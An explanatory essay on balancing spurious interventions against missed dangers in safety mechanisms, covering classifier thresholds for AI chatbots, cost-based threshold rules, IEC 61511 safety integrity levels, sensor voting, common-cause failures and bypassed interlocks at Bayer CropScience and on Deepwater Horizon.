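# Cutting false refusals and spurious interventions: commercial pressure and safety margins in AI

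## False alarms, missed dangers and safety margins

A safety mechanism is a device, program or procedure that interrupts an activity when it becomes dangerous. Chemical plants have automatic systems that close valves and stop pumps when the pressure gets too high. Many cars brake automatically when their sensors detect an obstacle. Companies that run AI chatbots train their models to decline harmful requests, and some add a classifier, an automated system that sorts requests or answers into those to allow and those to block. These mechanisms all rely on imperfect measurements, so they sometimes intervene when there is no danger and sometimes fail to intervene when there is.

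A spurious intervention is an action by a safety mechanism when no danger is present. For example, a broken sensor in a plant reads high and shuts down a process that was running normally, which engineers call a spurious trip. A car brakes hard on the motorway for the shadow of a bridge. A chatbot declines to explain how to "kill" a frozen program, which is a false refusal. A demand is an occasion when the mechanism is needed, and the opposite error, a missed demand, is a failure to act on one. For example, the pressure really rises and the valve stays open, the car does not brake for a pedestrian, or the chatbot gives a poisoner instructions that work.

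A safety mechanism intervenes when measured danger or suspicion reaches a threshold. The threshold may be a pressure in an industrial plant, while in a classifier it is usually a score that represents the estimated probability that a request is harmful. At a given threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which the mechanism intervenes, and recall is the share of dangerous cases in which it intervenes. At 90% recall, the mechanism misses one dangerous case in ten.

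Operators seldom set the threshold for intervention exactly where harm begins. The distance between the two points is the safety margin. If a pressure vessel bursts at 30 bar and the shutdown starts at 24, the margin is six bar, which leaves time for the valve to close and allows for a sensor that reads a little low. For a classifier, the margin is the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks out of caution, which is how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term. Many spurious interventions happen inside the margin, so narrowing it is an obvious way to reduce them.

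### Moving the threshold and improving detection

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the compromises available with one mechanism, with one point for each threshold. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016), an encyclopedia entry, describes the usual layout, which has the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. A threshold so high that nothing reaches it puts the point in the bottom left corner, with no false alarms and no catches, and one so low that everything reaches it puts the point in the top right. Random guessing would give the diagonal between those corners. A useful mechanism's curve bows above the diagonal towards the top left corner, where a mechanism would catch every danger and never raise a false alarm.

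Raising the threshold moves the operating point down and to the left along the curve, so false alarms fall and misses rise. A more accurate sensor, better training data or a more capable classifier replaces the whole curve with one closer to the top left corner, which lets the operator have fewer of both. Many chemical plants get part of this benefit by requiring two out of three sensors to agree before a shutdown.

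An operator can also cut complaints by permitting something it used to block. This scope change doesn't show that accuracy has changed, since the mechanism may be just as good or bad as before at recognising what remains forbidden.

### A million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The company can run its classifier at either of two thresholds.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
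|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 10 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | about 1% | about 8% |

When the company moves from the strict setting to the loose one, complaints fall by 90% and misses rise tenfold. A better classifier, with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would have cut complaints by the same 90% and still missed only one case. Nobody could distinguish the two changes by looking only at complaints, so the company would have to measure recall before and after.

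In the last row of the table, a classifier that errs on only 1% of harmless requests still blocks about a hundred of them for every harmful one, because only one request in 10,000 is harmful. That frequency is called the base rate, and test results can mislead when the test set has a different one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived the correction. If a classifier learned from a collection that was half harmful, and correctly puts a request at 99% likely to be harmful there, the same request is only about 1% likely to be harmful in the chatbot's real traffic.

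Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing between the settings. The strict one classifies 99.0% of requests correctly and the loose one 99.9%, but a classifier that blocked nothing would be more accurate than both, with 100 errors in a million requests. Standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy, which, as Elkan pointed out, means intervening only when danger is more likely than not. He noted that when one class is rare, one widely used method often puts every case in the common class, which makes the classifier useless if missing a rare case does serious harm.

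### Where the threshold should be

If the two errors have known costs, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that danger is present, C_false the cost of a spurious intervention and C_miss the cost of a missed demand, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Intervening is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding back is a mistake only if there is danger, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Intervention is the cheaper course when

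(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The probability of danger at which the mechanism should intervene depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the mechanism should intervene whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. In the table above, the loose setting avoids about 9,000 false blocks and adds nine misses, so it is the better choice if a miss is less than about 1,000 times as bad as a false block. That may well be true of requests for spam, but it is very hard to believe of requests for help with a biological weapon.

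Elkan's own version of the rule also counts the costs and benefits of correct decisions. In his example, a bank must approve or refuse a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the sum, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 3.8%, but a $100 payment only above about 15.5%. It is right to refuse large payments at this low threshold even though many of those it refuses will be honest.

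The bank can work this way because it sees fraud every day and knows what each case cost. A plant owner also knows what a day of lost production costs. C_false is therefore usually known, but C_miss is hard to estimate for a rare catastrophe. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, a study of the US law on nuclear accident insurance, Dubin and Rothwell took the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 as evidence that an accident could cost the public less than it cost the utility. Chernobyl, seven years later, did enormous damage off site. If an operator knows only that a miss costs between a thousand and a million times as much as a false alarm, the right threshold could be anywhere between 0.1% and 0.0001%, which is too wide a range for the rule to give much guidance.

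An operator that counts only its own losses will set C_miss too low, and therefore the threshold too high, whenever most of the harm falls on others. Insurance can correct this, but only if premiums rise with risk. Dubin and Rothwell argued that charging owners of riskier reactors more would produce more safety than charging all owners the same amount.

Operators also cannot wait to learn the number from experience. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) contrasted everyday workplace injuries, which are frequent enough to count, with accidents such as a reactor meltdown. The acceptable rate of such accidents is so low that designers cannot learn from a series of them and have to rely on predictive models instead.

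### Why the pressure runs one way

At the strict setting in the example, the system refuses 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one it lets through. Some of the people refused complain, and some cancel their subscriptions. The person who received the harmful answer got what they asked for and has no reason to report it. The contrast is greater in a plant, where every spurious trip stops production and somebody has to explain it, while a shutdown system that has failed unnoticed looks exactly like a working one until the pressure rises. An operator that responds to feedback will therefore hear many reasons to raise the threshold and hardly any to lower it, at least until there is an accident.

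Rasmussen, who worked for decades on industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave the best-known account of where such pressure leads. He pictured the people in an organisation as moving within a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first puts the company out of business, crossing the second makes the workload unbearable, and crossing the third makes operation unsafe. Managers push away from the economic boundary and staff look for ways to save effort, and both tend to move the organisation towards the safety boundary. People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the jostling of gas molecules. By doing so, they discover where they can save effort and money, and over time the whole organisation moves closer to the safety boundary.

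Good engineering keeps people from noticing that safety margins are shrinking, because hazardous plants have several layers of defence and a breach in one "has no immediate, visible effect" as long as the others hold. How close any one person is to disaster depends on the margins that people in other departments have already given up. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different places, trying to save time or money, made choices about passenger numbers, loading, berths and schedules that together caused the ship to capsize. In his view, once such conditions exist, if one trigger does not set off the accident, another will.

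Rasmussen did not think safety margins should be as wide as possible, because people adapt to a wider margin and use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it, and argued that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that will erode unpredictably. This is a respectable argument for reducing false alarms, since staff whose plant shuts down every week for no reason will be tempted to disable the shutdown system.

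Later writers have applied the idea to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that the migration is predictable and that operators can watch for early signs of it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that competition between the leading AI companies has shifted the burden of proof onto whoever asks for caution. In their account, each release that passes without disaster makes the next one easier to approve, without anyone deliberately weighing lives against revenue. Their evidence comes from the Challenger space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and they concede that these cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

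That concession points to a serious weakness in the drift model. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, complain that industry adopts safety theories before anyone has tested them, and that researchers then elaborate the theories without checking their predictions. They regard accidents as especially poor evidence, since each is so rare and complex that it "affords too many interpretations" to correct a theory. They are criticizing the whole discipline, but much of Rasmussen's evidence comes from accidents. An investigator who searches the records of a capsized ferry for small economies will find them, but might well find as many in the records of ferries that never capsized.

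The restructuring of the US electricity market came close to providing a proper test. Utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers that had to compete, and some policymakers feared that safety would suffer. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others and found an improvement. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a re-analysis that corrected problems of data and method, found a much smaller effect, and no statistically significant effect before 2008. Neither study found the decline in safety that a simple reading of Rasmussen would predict. However, the re-analysis measures safety by unplanned emergency shutdowns, which cost the owner money whether or not they were necessary, so a competitive owner has a strong reason to prevent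 them. A count of shutdowns is a poor way to detect hidden decay in a backup system, which costs the owner nothing until the system is needed.

### How much a clean record proves

An operator that has loosened a safety mechanism and seen no harm can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on how often the mechanism misses real dangers. If n independent tests produce no miss, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 3/n. Only tests that present a real danger count towards n, because a harmless case cannot produce a miss.

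If the true miss rate is m, the chance of n tests in a row without a miss is (1 − m)^n. The upper bound is the value of m at which this chance is 5%, so n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume a technique is safe because none of their patients has yet come to harm. Space shuttle managers made the same mistake before Challenger broke up in 1986, taking comfort from the 24 missions the shuttle had flown without losing a crew. If those flights are treated as independent trials, 24 successes are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as about 12% per flight.

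The bound is a worst case, so operators should be wary of using it as an estimate in the cost rule. A new classifier that has missed nothing in 30 tests has a bound of 10%, and would look five times worse than an old one with a known miss rate of 2%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such caution can backfire in later decisions, and write that "It is better to be candid than conservative". They advise combining the test results with whatever else is known about the risk.

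The rule requires many tests when a mechanism is very reliable. Plant engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that a safety mechanism fails to act when the plant needs it. To show directly that a PFD is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 demands without a failure, but a plant may have only one demand in several years. Rasmussen describes a solution for nuclear plants, in which engineers build several independent defences and check each separately. If two such defences each fail once in 100 demands, they will fail together once in 10,000. Engineers can support that figure with 300 failure-free tests of each defence, whereas testing the pair as a unit would take 30,000. The calculation is wrong if the same budget cut has weakened both defences, because their failures are then no longer independent.

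Chatbot tests can also lack independence. A company can generate 3,000 harmful test prompts in an afternoon, but if they are rewordings of ten questions, they provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests. People who want a harmful answer will also look for wording the testers did not think of.

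## How chemical plants limit spurious trips

Before a chemical plant starts up, its engineers estimate how often each safety instrumented function will fail to act when needed and how often it will act unnecessarily. Each function guards against one particular hazard. Sensors measure a condition such as pressure, a logic solver (usually a small dedicated computer) determines from the readings whether action is needed, and a final element, usually a valve, carries it out. Torres-Echeverria (2009), in *Modelling and Optimization of Safety Instrumented Systems*, describes a function that protects a chemical reactor. If either the temperature or the pressure gets too high, the logic solver closes a valve to cut off the feed before the reaction runs away.

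This equipment can fail in two ways. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to do its job. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide from the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives the example of a valve that has jammed open. The fault stays hidden until somebody tests the valve or the plant needs it. A safe failure makes the function act when it isn't needed, or brings it closer to doing so. If the air line to the same valve breaks, the valve closes and the plant stops. Engineers usually design a function to trip when it loses power or air, so many faults that could have been dangerous cause spurious trips instead.

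Failures that cause spurious trips are conventionally called "safe", though the term can mislead. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, mention an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. They also note that a function can trip spuriously when nothing is broken, as when a fire detector responds to reflected sunlight or to the real flame of a welder's torch.

Engineers grade a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that a plant seldom needs, each level is a band of PFD:

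| Level | PFD | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

### Two limits in one specification

These bands appear in *Functional safety* (IEC, 2016), the first part of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industries. The commission's catalogue (IEC, 2026) still lists this edition, with an amendment from 2017.

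The standard sets a fixed order for the decisions, starting with the hazards. The company must list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each event would be, and then work out how much more it must reduce the risk. Suppose the pressure in a vessel would rise dangerously once in ten years, and the company will accept a burst vessel no more than once in 2,000 years. The safety function may then fail on at most one demand in 200. That is a PFD of 0.005, so the company needs a SIL 2 function.

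The standard does not fix the acceptable level of risk. A note mentions the principle, common in many countries, of adding protection until its cost becomes disproportionate to the gain in safety. This is a looser version of Elkan's cost rule that leans towards safety, since a cost can somewhat exceed the benefit without being disproportionate to it.

The company then writes a safety requirements specification for the designers. Clause 10.3.2 lists what belongs in it, including the pressure or temperature at which the function trips, how fast it must respond, how often staff will test it and its SIL. The list also includes a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each function. A later clause obliges the designers to meet the whole specification, so they may not meet the limit on spurious trips by missing the protection target. They must also show by calculation that the PFD meets its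 target. If it doesn't, they must improve the devices that contribute most to the problem and calculate again.

Engineers take the limit on spurious trips less seriously than the PFD. Ye (2020) writes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that they often ignore it, partly because a spurious trip counts as a safe failure. Neither IEC 61511 nor the more general standard behind it, IEC 61508, gives a formula for the spurious trip rate.

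The standard doesn't suggest a value for the limit either. Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a member of the American committee for these standards since 1994, said in a 2025 company podcast that the right limit is sometimes infinity. If a batch plant can restart within five minutes of a trip, he said, its owner has no reason to calculate the rate. Where trips matter, he thought a blanket limit of one every five or ten years was reasonable.

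Marszal harshly criticized setting a separate limit for each function, because the owner cares about how often the plant stops. If a plant has 30 functions and each trips spuriously once in ten years, the plant will stop about three times a year even though every function is within its limit. IEC (2003) included the limit but not the words "for each" function, which were added later.

### What a spurious trip costs

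Spurious trips reduce a plant's production, and Ye gives two reasons why they also make the plant less safe. People are tempted to disable a function that keeps tripping. They also have to investigate and restart the process after every trip, which gives them more chances to make a mistake.

Restarting is dangerous because staff must carry out many steps they rarely perform, on equipment that is not in its usual state. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, incidents are five times as frequent during startup as during normal operation, and half of all refinery incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The first figure comes from a 1992 review of large property losses, so it may not describe plants today.

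The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) describes several recent accidents, including one at a DuPont insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. A unit there shut down on 10 November 2014, and a solid then formed in a pipe and blocked it. Workers took several days to find the blockage. They cleared it with hot water and opened valves to relieve the pressure, which let toxic liquid methyl mercaptan into a vent pipe with open drains inside a building. Four employees died.

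Such cases show what can go wrong after a shutdown, but not how many accidents spurious trips cause. The statistics cover all startups, including those after months of maintenance in which workers have opened and rebuilt the equipment. Restarting a few hours after a false alarm may well be less hazardous.

In some plants, the trip itself can damage equipment. Marszal's example in the Kenexis podcast is the hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. If its reaction starts to run away, a large valve opens and vents the reactor to the flare. The sudden drop in pressure can strip the protective lining from the reactor wall, which may later corrode and leak. Many designers therefore make this valve stay shut when it loses its air supply. This prevents one kind of spurious trip, but it makes a loss of air a dangerous failure, so the standard requires equipment to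 detect the loss and raise an alarm.

### One sensor, two or three

Designers can change both error rates by installing several sensors and choosing how many must agree before the function trips. The notation 1oo2, or "one out of two", means that either of two sensors can cause a trip. The common arrangements are 1oo1, 1oo2, 2oo2 and 2oo3.

The formulas for PFD follow from dangerous faults staying hidden between tests. If a sensor averages d dangerous undetected failures per year and is tested every T years, the chance that it has failed by a time t after a test is about d × t. This chance rises from zero to dT and drops back to zero at the next test, so its average is dT/2.

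In 1oo2, the function is lost only if both sensors fail. The chance of that at time t is (dt)², which averages (dT)²/3. In 2oo2, the function is lost if either sensor fails, so the PFD is twice that of a single sensor. In 2oo3, the function is lost if any two of the three sensors fail. There are three possible pairs, so the PFD is three times that of 1oo2. In the lecture notes *TPK4120*, Vatn (2022) derives these results as cases of one general formula.

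To estimate the rate of spurious trips, let s be the number of safe failures per sensor per year and r the repair time in years. With 1oo2, a safe failure of either sensor stops the plant, so the rate is 2s. With 2oo2, a first sensor fails 2s times a year, and the probability that the other fails before technicians repair the first is about sr, so the rate is about 2s²r. With 2oo3, any of the three sensors can fail first and either of the remaining two can complete the trip, so the rate is about 3s × 2sr, or 6s²r.

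Suppose each sensor has 0.02 dangerous undetected failures and 0.1 safe failures a year, staff test it once a year, and a repair takes 72 hours, or 0.0082 years. Suppose also, for now, that the sensors fail independently.

| Voting | PFD formula | PFD | Trip rate formula | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | dT/2 | 0.01 | s | 0.1 |
| 1oo2 | (dT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2s | 0.2 |
| 2oo2 | dT | 0.02 | 2s²r | 0.00016 |
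| 2oo3 | (dT)² | 0.0004 | 6s²r | 0.0005 |

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which needed a PFD of 0.005 or less, also allowed no more than one spurious trip in ten years. Only 2oo3 meets both requirements. A single sensor just meets the trip requirement, but its PFD is twice the permitted value. Adding a second sensor in 1oo2 gives far more protection than necessary but causes a spurious trip every five years. Rewiring the same two sensors as 2oo2 almost eliminates spurious trips but leaves a PFD four times the permitted value.

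Lundteigen and Rausand write that for arrangements like 1oo2, "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations". This is true as long as any one sensor can stop the plant. A 2oo3 arrangement gives about 25 times the protection of a single sensor and 200 times fewer trips, but the company must buy and maintain two more sensors. Changing from 1oo1 to 2oo2 also requires new equipment, but it reduces protection as well as trips, because the function is now disabled if either of two sensors jams. A two-stage AI classifier has the same weakness if both stages must flag a request before the system blocks it.

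For this reason, Kenexis recommends 2oo2 only where the required SIL is low. A plant could recover the lost protection by testing more often, since the PFD is proportional to the time between tests. If staff test a 2oo2 pair every six months, its PFD is 0.01, the same as a single sensor tested yearly. But each test takes work and gives technicians a chance to leave something disconnected, and the standard calls for designers to allow for failures that the tests cause.

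The low trip rates for 2oo2 and 2oo3 also depend on somebody noticing the first safe failure promptly. Ye assumes that diagnostics or routine inspections will reveal most such failures. If they went unnoticed until the yearly test, 2oo3 would trip about 0.03 times a year, roughly 60 times the rate in the table.

### Failures with a shared cause

Real sensors do not fail independently. They may share a manufacturing defect, a blocked pipe connection or a technician who calibrates all of them wrongly on the same afternoon. Engineers usually allow for this with a number called beta, the fraction of a sensor's failures that strike all the sensors at once. A beta of 10% gives these results:

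| Voting | PFD | Share from common causes | Spurious trips a year | Share from common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.01 | – | 0.1 | – |
| 1oo2 | 0.0011 | 90% | 0.2 | – |
| 2oo2 | 0.019 | 5% | 0.0101 | 99% |
| 2oo3 | 0.0013 | 76% | 0.0104 | 96% |

For 2oo3, shared dangerous failures contribute 0.1 × 0.02 / 2, or 0.001, to the PFD, and independent failures contribute (0.9 × 0.02)², or about 0.0003. Shared safe failures cause 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, trips a year, and independent ones cause about 0.0004. 2oo3 is still better than a single sensor, but by a factor of about eight for protection and ten for trips, instead of 25 and 200. Both 1oo2 and 2oo3 have dropped from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

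If one failure in ten affects every sensor, no voting arrangement can reduce spurious trips by much more than a factor of ten. In a table in the Kenexis guide, 2oo2 voting reduces them by a factor of about 1,500, which would be possible only if the two devices shared almost no causes of failure.

Common causes also narrow the gap in PFD between the two safer designs. The PFD of 2oo3 was three times that of 1oo2 when the sensors were independent, but now it is only about 20% higher. The 1oo2 design still trips nearly 20 times as often. Adding a third sensor in a one-out-of-three arrangement would lower the PFD only from 0.0011 to 0.0010 and add another source of spurious trips. The company would do better to reduce beta, for example by buying sensors that work on different principles, which Torres-Echeverria recommends as a defence against common causes.

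Staggered tests are a cheaper improvement. Vatn calculates that testing the two sensors of a 1oo2 pair six months apart, instead of on the same day, reduces the PFD from independent failures by 38%. Faults accumulate between tests, and staggering ensures that the two sensors are never both at the end of their interval. In this example, though, independent failures account for only a tenth of the PFD.

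Voting among sensors doesn't make the rest of the function more reliable. The function's spurious trip rate is the sum of the rates for its sensors, logic solver and valves, and its PFD is very nearly the sum of theirs. According to industry guidance that Torres-Echeverria quotes, 2oo3 is common for sensors and logic solvers, but valves are usually arranged as 1oo1, 1oo2 or 2oo2. One function that Ye describes has three voting pressure sensors followed by two valves in the same pipe, either of which can stop the flow. If those valves failed as often as the sensors in the example, they would cause 0.2 spurious trips a year, about 20 times as many as the sensors, and the company would exceed its limit after all. A designer may therefore still have to choose between protection and fewer trips when arranging the valves, or pay for more reliable valves.

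### How far to trust the figures

Published methods differ in how they count shared failures. With the numbers used here, and counting only safe failures, the three methods that Lundteigen and Rausand compare give 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 spurious trips a year for 1oo2, so the choice of method hardly matters there. For 2oo3, two of the methods give 0.01, while the Norwegian PDS method gives 0.02 because it includes shared causes that disable two sensors but not the third. The same correction raises the PFD of 2oo3 from 0.0013 to about 0.0023. Ye also found a mistake in the formula for two-out-of-four voting in a widely used American technical report.

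Beta is harder to establish than the formulas. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, reports that many plants use values between 1% and 5% for equipment they know well and have installed carefully. At 5%, the 2oo3 arrangement has a PFD of about 0.0009 and meets SIL 3, but at 10% it does not. A designer who needs SIL 3 can therefore reach it by assuming a lower beta, without changing any equipment.

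In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) drew on some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six petroleum facilities, which pointed to higher betas than many data sources give. Dangerous failures and spurious trips may also need different betas. As Lundteigen and Rausand observe, a sticking actuator can keep a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early, so a checklist designed for dangerous failures may give the wrong beta for trips.

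The basic failure rates are uncertain too. IEC 61511 requires data from similar devices in similar conditions, but a note in the standard calls the lack of such data a "recurrent shortcoming" of these calculations. The standard calls for an upper confidence limit of at least 70%, which is less strict than the 95% in the rule of three. A company that has seen no dangerous failures needs about 60 sensor-years of experience to support the rate of 0.02 at 70% confidence, and about 150 at 95%.

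Partly for this reason, the standard requires a minimum amount of redundancy as well as a calculation. Generally, a SIL 3 function must still work after one dangerous fault, and a SIL 4 function after two. That rules out 2oo2 for SIL 3, however low its calculated PFD. In another Kenexis podcast, Marszal explained that the committee did not believe everyone could do the calculation well, and thought there was "a lot of really crappy failure rate data out there". Designers may use less redundancy for some simpler equipment if the extra devices would make the process less safe overall, but they must justify and document the exception.

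The simple formulas also leave out some failures. They assume that every test finds every hidden fault and leaves the sensor as good as new. They cover random hardware failures but not design errors. If an engineer specified too high a trip pressure, the trip would come too late even if all three sensors worked. The PFD in the design file is therefore a forecast, which the company can check only against the results of its own tests, trips and demands once the plant is running.

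## How plants record bypassed and inhibited protection

Much of this checking happens in proof tests. A technician simulates the danger, for instance by raising the pressure at a sensor, and watches whether the valve closes. This reveals faults hidden since the last test. The technician should write down what was wrong before repairing anything. If someone cleans and recalibrates a sensor just before its test, it will pass, but the test won't show how it would have performed the day before.

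The company can use test results to check the failure rate its designers assumed. Suppose a plant has 60 sensors, each expected to have 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year. Over two rounds of yearly tests, technicians should find two or three failures. If they find six, either the plant has been unlucky (the chance of six or more is about 4%) or the assumed rate is too low. Six failures in 120 sensor-years is a rate of 0.05, which gives a function with a single sensor a PFD of 0.025 instead of 0.01. Testing every five months would bring the PFD back to roughly the design figure.

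Staff also need to log every trip and find out whether it was spurious or a response to a real demand. Even when all the equipment works perfectly, a plant can be less protected than designed because demands come more often than expected. In the earlier example, the pressure was expected to rise dangerously once in ten years, so a PFD of 0.005 meant one burst vessel in 2,000 years. If the log shows three real demands in five years, the true rate may be nearer 0.6 a year, and the same PFD would mean a burst about once in 330 years. Three successful trips are good evidence that the valve works, but they also suggest that the plant relies on it six times as much as its designers intended.

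### What a bypass costs

Staff often have good reasons to bypass a safety function temporarily. Testing a sensor could otherwise shut down a running plant, and a function that trips on low flow would prevent anyone from starting the pump. Well-run plants issue a permit for each bypass. The permit records what is disabled, why, who approved it, when the approval expires and what will substitute for the function, such as an operator who watches the pressure gauge and has orders to close the valve by hand.

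The time limit matters because even a short bypass can outweigh all the hidden faults in the equipment. Take a function with a PFD of 0.01 that is in bypass for 2% of the year, or about a week. For the other 98% of the time it fails on one demand in a hundred, and during the bypass it fails on all of them:

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0298

The function is therefore unavailable about 3% of the time, three times the design figure. The proportional increase is larger for more reliable functions. If the PFD is 0.001, the same week of bypass makes the function 21 times as likely to fail on demand.

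A good substitute restores most of the lost protection. If the operator at the gauge catches nine demands out of ten, the overall figure for the first function falls from 0.0298 to about 0.012. This calculation assumes the operator has no other work, which is seldom true when a plant is in trouble.

The calculation also assumes that demands are no more likely during the bypass than at other times. Many bypasses happen at startup, when incidents are reportedly five times as frequent as in normal operation. If demands were five times as frequent during the bypassed week, about 9% of the year's demands would occur in that week, and the function would fail on about one demand in ten.

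### The interlocks at Bayer CropScience

Two workers died after a bypass of this kind at a Bayer CropScience insecticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, on 28 August 2008. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported its investigation in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). The vessel that exploded, the residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, so that the plant could burn the waste solvent as fuel. Operators were supposed to partly fill it with clean solvent and heat the solvent to 135 °C before adding methomyl. Methomyl decomposes in hot solvent about as fast as it is added, but it accumulates in a cold vessel. Once the accumulated methomyl starts to decompose, the heat it gives off speeds up the reaction.

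Two interlocks, controls that block an action until conditions are safe, were meant to keep the feed valve shut if the vessel was too cold or its contents were not circulating. Both were in bypass that night. Control-room operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers working on a new control system had left the circulation interlock disabled.

Some operators habitually bypassed the temperature interlock because the heater could warm the solvent only to about 130 °C, short of the 135 °C threshold. They would open the feed valve by hand and let the heat from the decomposing methomyl supply the last few degrees. Earlier startups of this kind had ended safely. In the terms used here, the interlock was intervening inside its safety margin, and the operators had some reason to think it too strict. But the bypass removed the threshold altogether instead of lowering it to 130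 °C. On 28 August the crew skipped the solvent fill and began feeding methomyl into a nearly empty, unheated vessel at about four in the morning. Fourteen hours later the contents were at only 60 to 65 °C. The temperature then began to climb, and the vessel burst at 10:33 that evening.

The American version of IEC 61511 calls for key locks or passwords on bypass switches. Bayer had protected the interlock with a password that the operators did not have, but according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass systems they found troublesome during startup. A Bayer team reviewing the unit's hazards in 2005 noticed that operators could make unauthorized changes to the old control system, but did not recommend tighter access control. The same team apparently did not know about the weak heater, and assumed that the interlocks would always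 be on.

The investigators concluded that the bypass led directly to the explosion, and called the two interlocks the most important layer of protection against a build-up of methomyl. The explosion also depended on other failures. A solvent imbalance upstream had left the feed with up to 40% methomyl, nearly twice the normal concentration. Nobody took the required sample from the vessel, and the night shift did not tell the day shift that it had started filling the vessel. A working temperature interlock would still have kept the valve shut.

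Operators also bypassed a second protection, a trip that stopped the centrifuges when the liquid in them rose too high. The level really was too high, because the methomyl had stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. This was a symptom of the imbalance that was sending concentrated methomyl to the residue treater. The operators took the trip for a nuisance because a faulty relay was already stopping the centrifuges unnecessarily, and they thought the two problems were connected.

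### The alarm on Deepwater Horizon

The best-known case of a silenced alarm is much less clear. On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, owned by Transocean and working for BP, lost control of its well in the Gulf of Mexico. Gas spread across the decks and exploded, killing 11 people. That July the rig's chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, testified that he had found the fire alarm system "inhibited" about a year earlier. He was told that everyone from the rig's manager down did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m., the Los Angeles Times reported in *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010). He said he had complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion.

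The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) states that the crew had inhibited certain gas detectors, which still reported gas to the control panel but no longer sounded an alarm. Fox News reported that the general alarm, which warned the whole rig, failed to go off as a result. But according to the Coast Guard, the general alarm was manual by design, and procedure required the officer on watch to sound it once two gas detectors had activated. Several detectors activated, and she acknowledged their alarms, but she did not sound the general alarm until after the explosions began. She testified, "It was a lot to take in."

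Transocean replied that a person on the bridge controlled the general alarm, and that this was not "done as a matter of convenience". The shipping website gCaptain also defended the practice in its *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, noting that welding smoke or shower steam can set off a detector and that the bridge still sees the warning. Transocean's claim that all the individual alarms had been in good condition and not bypassed was less convincing. An audit for BP in September 2009 had found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. It also found a panel in the drillers' cabin showing faults and overrides that the two men on duty did not know about. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that some gas detectors were still bypassed or inoperable on the night of the accident.

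The investigators' summary lists the bypassed gas alarms among failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit, but their account of the evening gives little reason to think that the inhibited alarms caused any deaths. The bridge received gas warnings, and the first explosion followed almost at once. Most of the dead were on or near the drill floor, where the crew already knew that the well was blowing out. An earlier general alarm might have helped people elsewhere, some of whom were injured in the engine control room and the living quarters, but that alarm was delayed because an officer with too little training was overwhelmed.

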